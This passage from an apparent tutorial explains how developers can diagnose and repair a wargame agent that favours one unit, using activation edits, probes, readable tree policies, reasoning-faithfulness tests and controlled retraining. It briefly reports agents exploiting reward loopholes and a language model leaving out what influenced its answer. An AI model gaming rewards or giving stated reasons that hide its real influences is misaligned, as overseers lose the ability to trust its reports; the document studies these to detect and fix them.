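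A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns the image into a move. About halfway through this network, they form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked at the channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. To test this, they took those channels' activations from one maze and inserted them while the network was processing another. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the first maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

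When the researchers also raised just one of the 32,768 activations, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they couldn't steer it to every part of the maze, and moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than editing all 11 channels. The network therefore probably had other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found.

A second kind of edit is closer to what the developers at the crossing need. The researchers recorded the activations h with the cheese in the maze and again without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Then they subtracted it while the agent was choosing:

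h′ = h − (h with cheese − h without cheese)

Subtracting the vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely across 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect on those moves, so an edit that fails in one direction may still work in the other.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. This would be a problem at the crossing. If the developers recorded the difference between a position with Alder and one without, subtracting it might make the agent act as if no unit were there. Other units would stop escorting Alder, but they would stop escorting any unit that the network had lost track of. A better comparison keeps the unit and changes only its name:

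v = h(unit named Alder) − h(same unit named Unit 5)

Suppose Alder retreats on 70% of the turns when an enemy threatens it, and Unit 5 retreats on 35%. If subtracting v lowers Alder's rate to about 35% and doesn't change the other units' moves, the developers have found activity that represents Alder's identity and affects the retreats. They should also subtract a random vector of the same size. If that lowers the rate just as much, the edit is just disrupting play. If subtracting v has no effect, the identity may still affect the choice through another part of the network, as the undiscovered cheese-tracking suggests.

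Making this edit at the input would only repeat the identity swap, but deeper in the network the developers can edit one part at a time. Many agents use the same early layers for the policy and the critic, then split into two branches. If an edit to the critic's branch removes its overestimate of Alder's worth, and an edit to the policy's branch stops the retreats, Alder's identity affects both branches. That result wouldn't rule out a bonus in the reward, because a bonus would have shaped both branches during training.

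### Probes and plans

Developers can find the relevant activity with a linear probe rather than by eye. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes that received only the picture of the board did far worse, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

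A probe can also find information that a network contains but doesn't use. It would almost certainly find Alder's identity, because it is in the input. Bush and colleagues therefore added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the agent take a long route where it would normally take a short one. They tested 200 levels of each type and compared the results with those from using random probes' vectors.

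| Edit | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, last layer | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, last layer | 80.6% | 4.1% |
| Box's route, first layer | 56.2% | 31.5% |

The last column shows that even a random edit to the activations made the agent take the longer route in more than a quarter of the levels in the first row. A random edit might likewise stop some of Alder's retreats at the crossing, so a control is necessary.

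Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a similar Sokoban network and read its plans directly from the channels, without probes. They sorted its 96 channels by hand and found 59 that stored the future paths of the agent or the boxes. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing 37 of them chosen at random still caused a drop of 41.3%.

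Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four other networks trained from different seeds. But they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the network they studied most closely, and Sokoban is much simpler than a battle between two armies. None of these networks commanded named units, so a search for a single channel that represents Alder might not find one.

### A policy that a person can read

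Developers can avoid some of this work by training an agent whose rules are readable from the start. A decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is an enemy within three squares?", and each path through them ends in a move. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains such a tree directly by reinforcement learning.

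Their case study uses the small game with a fixed goal and fixed lava that also appears in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. The agent solved the training version consistently. Its tree showed that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava, but not to seek the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Agents with neural networks made the same mistake, but nobody could have seen it by reading their policies. The researchers had reason to look for this fault, though, because the designers had built the game to test for misgeneralisation.

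A decision tree for the crossing might show favouritism as a check for whether the unit is Alder, followed by an earlier retreat if it is. The developers would see at once where the name affected the choice, but they still wouldn't know whether the check came from a survival bonus or an accident of training.

Readable policies can play much worse. The table shows average scores in four standard control tasks, where higher is better. The last column is for trees that copy a trained neural network instead of learning by themselves.

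| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL tree | Tree copied from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |

SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, counting both questions and final moves, while the copied trees in the table averaged about 292. A tree for a strategy game would probably need far more. Each question in these trees compares one input with one threshold, which makes the question easy to read but makes relations between units awkward to express. Suppose the agent has to decide whether an enemy is closer to Alder than to Unit 5, and each distance is a whole number from 1 to 20. A tree needs at least 38 questions to get every case right. If the developers supplied the difference between the distances as an extra input, one question would be enough, but they would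 have to know in advance which comparisons matter.

A SYMPOL tree is also a new agent, so it may not share the fault of the one under investigation. A tree can instead be made to copy the existing agent, but the copy can miss the behaviour that matters. If Alder is in danger on 1% of turns, a tree could match the agent's moves on 99% of turns and still be wrong every time Alder is in danger.

### A language model's stated reasons

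A language model often writes out its reasons before it moves. If it writes that Alder once saved the army at a bridge, the developers can test that reason by removing the bridge from its notes and checking whether it still protects Alder. But a model may leave out what influenced its choice, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did when it estimated the giraffes' spots.

Developers can test an agent's stated reason by changing it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a step that contradicts it, then runs the agent again from that point. Suppose a model withdraws Alder in 90 of 100 runs and gives two reasons, that Alder is the strongest unit and that holding the ford would win only 55% of the time. The developers replace the first reason with "Alder is no stronger than the others", and the model still withdraws Alder in 86 of 100 runs. When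 they restore that reason and change the estimate to 70%, the number falls to 35. The estimate clearly affects the decision to withdraw Alder, while the claim about strength has little or no effect. The developers should also read what the model writes after each edit, because it may restate the reason they removed.

*Why2Speak* (2026) combines several checks on a model that decides whether to intervene. It compares the model's decisions after complete reasoning, reasoning cut short, and neutral filler text. If filler works as well as the real reasoning, the decision doesn't depend on the reasoning's content. Probes on the model's activations show when its decision becomes predictable, and whether the kind of intervention it represents internally matches the one it outputs. At the crossing, a probe might predict a retreat before the model writes anything. That would suggest the reasons came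 after the choice, but the probe might only be detecting that Alder is in danger, which usually leads to a retreat.

*Why2Speak* also uses such a check in training. A correct decision earns up to 30% more reward if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. This encourages reasoning that affects the decision, but that reasoning may still omit some of the causes.

The model's written reasoning can affect an order and still leave out something that influenced it. Suppose the model again lowers its estimate for holding from 70% to 55%, this time only because the unit at risk is Alder. Changing the estimate would change the order, so a test would show that the reasoning matters. To find what the reasoning leaves out, the developers can run the same position many times under each name and compare the written estimates. If the average is 55% for Alder and 70% for Unit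 5, and the reasoning never mentions the name, the name is influencing the choice without being given as a reason.

This comparison needs only the model's text, but probes need its activations, which companies usually don't give to developers who use a model through an online service.

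## Retraining to confirm the cause and remove it

The tests so far study trained agents. They can narrow down the cause, but two agents with the same habit may have learned it for different reasons. To check a suspected cause, the developers can remove it, train new agents and see whether they still protect Alder. This gives the strongest evidence available because the developers choose the change and keep everything else the same. In ordinary training games, Alder's name, starting square and job always come together.

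Developers should change one thing at a time when they retrain the agent. Suppose they delete a survival bonus and also shuffle the units' names, and the gap between Alder's loss rate and Unit 5's disappears. They have repaired the agent without learning which change fixed it. If the bonus was the cause, it may still be in the next scenario's scoring code.

Chance also affects training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs on a simulated running task that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' results differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Anyone who had changed a setting between the groups would probably have credited the change. Agents' preferences can also vary between runs. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that were trained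 in the same way to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others the gem, and most still navigated well.

Suppose the original method makes an agent protect Alder in only one run out of three. After a change that does nothing, a single new run will look repaired two times in three, and five new runs will all look repaired 13% of the time. The developers therefore need a control, which means training several agents with the original code and new seeds. In this invented example, they suspect the bonus for seeing the far bank:

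| Version | Unit 5's loss rate minus Alder's, in five runs (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24, 29, 22, 27, 25 | 25.4 |
| Without the bonus | 3, −2, 6, 1, 4 | 2.4 |

Removing the bonus reduces the gap by 23 points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 27. The calculation counts each training run as one observation, regardless of how many games the agent then plays. Agarwal et al. (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that conclusions based on averages from a few runs, reported without their uncertainty, could differ substantially from those of a fuller analysis.

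*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs. If the gap has a standard deviation of s between runs, detecting a change of d with 80% probability takes about 15.7 × (s/d)² runs of each version. When s is 10 points, a 10-point change takes about 16 runs of each. For a 20-point change the formula gives four, but it slightly underestimates when the number of runs is this small, so five or six would be safer.

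That may take too much computing for a full strategy game. The colour and shape researchers simplified their maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes. They checked that the same preference still appeared, and could then train over 1,000 agents. The developers could similarly use a shorter battle with three units, provided the unchanged version protects Alder there too, and then confirm the result with a few full-sized runs.

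### Which change tests which cause

| Suspected cause | Change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| A reward term favours Alder | Delete the term, or pay it equally for all units | Alder and Unit 5 die about equally often |
| Training attached value to Alder's name | Shuffle the names among the units every game | The name no longer affects the loss rate |
| Alder always had the important job | Vary which unit holds the ford | The agent protects whichever unit holds the ford |
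| The agent has had little practice without Alder | Start some training games with a unit missing | Its estimates without Alder improve, and it begins to make the sacrifice |
| A language model's prompt or notes favour Alder | Reword the prompt, or clear the notes before each game | The retreats stop without any training |

Paying a survival bonus equally for all six units may close the gap but leave the agent too cautious with every one of them.

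Shuffling the names can also distinguish between causes. If the scoring rule lists Alder by name, the agent can still see which unit has that name and earn the bonus by saving it, so the gap will remain. If the bonus comes from the view, the agent will protect whichever unit starts on the hill. If the name mattered only because it accompanied something useful in training, the gap should close. The exception is an agent that harmlessly uses Alder's identity code to choose its reserve unit. In that case, the reserve unit should differ between training runs.

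The developers should remove each of the six units equally often when they train the agent to play with one missing. If they remove only Alder, the agent may become better at playing without Alder than without Unit 5.

Changing a language model's prompt takes far fewer resources than retraining, but the developers still need a control. If they use the model through an online service, the provider may update it, so they should run games with the old and new prompts over the same days.

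### From scratch or from the existing agent

Deleting a suspect reward term and continuing to train the existing agent takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it is a weaker test of the cause. Brown and Young's maze agents often kept their first preferences through a second stage of training. Suppose agents trained from scratch without the term show a gap of 2 points, while the old agent still shows a gap of 18 after further training without it. Someone who ran only the second experiment might wrongly conclude that the term did not cause the gap.

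Further training can still work well as a repair if it includes enough games in which saving Alder leads to a loss. When the agent saves Alder and wins anyway, training does little to change its behavior. The developers may also have to make the agent try more random moves, because agents usually make few by the end of training. The control is a copy of the old agent that trains for just as long with the old reward, since extra practice alone might reduce the gap.

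### Training on the agent's worst situations

Developers can add games in which saving Alder loses only if they know what to look for. Minimax-regret training searches for such situations automatically. An agent's regret in a level, meaning one starting situation, is

regret = best possible expected return − the agent's expected return

Ordinary training raises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If saving Alder reduces the win rate by 20 points, but only in 1% of training games, it lowers the average by 0.2 points, and training may end without correcting it. In minimax-regret training, a second program keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, so it would fill training with the games where saving Alder lowers the win rate by the full 20 points.

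Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove results for both kinds of training, assuming that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops within a small margin ε of the best value of its objective. In ordinary training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can still be within the margin if the share of levels that can expose that goal is no larger than ε. In minimax-regret training, any policy within the margin is also within ε of the best possible return on every mix of levels, because a perfect policy has no regret on any mix, so a policy within the margin has at most ε even on the worst one. The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see the whole situation, as in a wargame with hidden enemies.

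They tested the idea in three grid games. In the game most like the crossing, a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese, which lay on a dish in most training mazes. Reaching the dish also ended the game. The cheese corresponds to winning and the dish to Alder's survival. One regret-based method stored up to 4,096 high-regret levels and replayed them, and another also randomly edited the stored levels.

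When the editing method received exact regret values, it was robust in all three games even when exposing levels made up only 0.001% of the mix, whereas ordinary training needed 1% to 10%. If the edits could separate the cheese from the dish, the method could learn the right goal even when no original training maze separated them. Regret-based runs took about twice as long as ordinary ones, but in the dish game with the rarest exposing levels, most regret-based methods achieved more in 200 million steps than ordinary training did in 1,500 million.

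Another result suggests a simpler precaution. The researchers had made the dish easy to notice by entering its position six times in the mouse's input. When they entered it only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust. If a network at the crossing receives Alder's identity as a code, a fixed row and a label on the screen, removing the duplicates might make it rely less on the name.

Minimax-regret training relies on the reward being right, even in rare situations. If the scoring rule gives a bonus for Alder's survival, the search will find positions where the agent fails to collect that bonus, and training on them will make it protect Alder more reliably. The developers should therefore correct the reward first.

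They also need a good estimate of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret requires the best policy, which nobody can compute in a complex environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return. This estimate could fail at the crossing in two ways. If only Alder's sacrifice can win on the last turn and the agent never makes it, the highest and average returns are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 when the true regret is 1. Earlier in a battle, a single lucky win would raise the highest return to 1, making the regret look high even if the agent already plays perfectly.

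Methods that choose levels the agent solves only some of the time would also miss the last-turn sacrifice, because the agent never solves it. Choosing the levels with the lowest return doesn't work either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, about 80% of the stored mazes in one game had no route to the cheese in most of their tests. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that larger environments make this worse. Their new measure did better. The developers could also estimate regret from forced continuations, though this would take many extra games.

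### Random scenarios and networks that ignore order

Randomising the scenario is a simpler way to vary the training. Ellis and colleagues created SMACv2 because agents could win many of the original StarCraft battles with memorised moves. SMACv2 uses more realistic sight and attack ranges, and draws unit types and starting positions at random before each battle, so a unit's type and starting square can no longer be inferred from its identity code. Agents that received only their code and the time step failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps. At the crossing, random starting squares would break the link between Alder and the hill or the ford, but would not remove a bonus attached to Alder's name.

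Randomising makes the game harder to learn. Methods that had nearly perfect results in the original battles struggled with many of the new ones and rarely won when outnumbered, particularly with 20 units against 23. *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (2023) describes tests on SMACv2 that left out the random teams because these made it hard for units to form a stable way of communicating.

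The developers could instead hide the names by removing the identity codes and using a network that ignores the order of the units. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if the reward and the rules treat all agents alike, the best policy does too. With six identical units, such a network should therefore lose little performance, although two units with the same input will make the same choice. Liu and colleagues found that a critic ignoring order outperformed ordinary critics in a variety of tasks, including some with different kinds of agents.

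If only the critic were changed, the policy could still use the names. *SPECTra* (2025) adds that the rest of the training system, not just the network, must ignore the order in which units are listed. For example, a command to heal a teammate has to refer to that unit, not to a fixed number in a list.

An agent that can't see the names may still recognise Alder by its starting square. If the squares are random as well, a bonus of 0.15 for Alder's survival becomes, on average, 0.025 for each of the six units. The agent then stops favouring Alder but is slightly too cautious with all six, so hiding the names can conceal a faulty reward.

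### How repairs go wrong

A repair can open another loophole, as when StarCraft agents ran out of bounds to let the built-in player fight for them. If the developers added a penalty for Alder's retreats at the crossing, the agent could avoid it by never sending Alder forward, which would keep Alder as safe as before.

Protection can also move to another unit. If the developers remove the bonus for Alder but the agent is still rewarded for the view from the hill, it may guard whichever unit it sends there next. The developers should therefore compare the loss rates of all six units, allowing for chance. Even if every unit had a true loss rate of 28%, the highest and lowest rates measured over 500 games would differ by about 5 percentage points on average.

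If the side wins less often after retraining, Alder may have mattered, which the developers can check by deleting each unit in turn from saved games. Removing a shaping reward can also slow learning, so the new agent may just need more training. If its win rate is still rising when training stops, it is too early to judge the repair. The developers could also replace the deleted term with a potential-based shaping reward, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

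### A pass mark fixed in advance

The developers should decide what counts as a successful repair before they see any results. The limits below are invented, and the designers would have to choose their own:

| Test of the repaired agent | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Win rate in the original scenario | At most 2 points below that of the unchanged agents |
| Effect of the name in an identity swap | Within 5 points of zero |
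| Sacrifices in new positions | Alder's rate within 10 points of Unit 5's |
| Win rate given up in the worst tenth of those positions | At most 5 points on average |

The whole 95% interval should fall within the limit. A statistically insignificant gap isn't enough, because almost any gap is insignificant in a small test. With loss rates near 28% and 100 games for each name, a measured gap of 4 points has an interval from about −8 to 16, so the agent fails. With 2,000 games for each name, the margin shrinks to about 2.8 points, and a measured gap of 1.5 points would pass. Checking the win-rate limit takes more games. If both versions win about 66% of their games, showing that the new one is at most 2 points worse takes about 4,300 games with each, even if their measured win rates are equal.

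*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends separating final tests from training curves and running them under fixed conditions. For the crossing, that means the same opponents throughout, no random exploratory moves, and test positions the agent hasn't trained on. The book also recommends reporting the worst results when safety matters. If the agent gives up nothing in 45 of 50 positions and 20 points in each of the other five, the average is 2 points overall but 20 in the worst tenth. The developers should then measure those five positions again with new games.

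The developers also have to test the particular agent they plan to release. In the colour and shape study, researchers trained 512 agents that differed only in their random seeds, and only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a few other agents trained the same way would probably have missed that preference. If the developers train five agents and pick the one with the smallest gap, they should test it again on new games, since its gap may have been small by luck. They should also test on new games after each failed repair, and report how many repairs they tried.

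### When the designers want the unit protected

The investigation may lead the designers to realise that they do want Alder to survive, perhaps because it will be needed in the next battle. A reward that counts only wins is then misspecified because it leaves this out. Keeping the accidental habit would be risky, since it might disappear in a new scenario or cost more wins than the designers would accept. They should write the wish into the reward with an explicit weight w:

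reward = (1 for a win) + w × (1 if Alder is alive at turn 30)

If they would give up 5 percentage points of win rate to turn Alder's certain death into certain survival, the weight w is 0.05. Weights add up across units, so if each of the six has a weight of 0.05, a plan that saves five more of them could justify giving up 25 points.

The designers also have to decide whether survival matters in a defeat. In the forced continuations, a bonus of 0.15 made withdrawing better than holding (0.6825 against 0.62). Withdrawing wins 54% of the time. If Alder survives in 95% of both wins and losses, and the bonus counts only when the side wins, withdrawing is worth 0.54 + 0.15 × 0.54 × 0.95, or about 0.617, which makes holding slightly better.

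With the simple bonus of 0.05, the pass mark also changes. The agent should save Alder when this lowers the chance of winning by less than the break-even weight, and sacrifice it when the drop is clearly larger. An agent that saves Alder regardless of the drop still fails. A language model's prompt should describe the same trade-off, for example by asking it to save Alder unless this lowers the chance of winning by more than about five percentage points. "Protect Alder if possible" would leave the weight up to the model.
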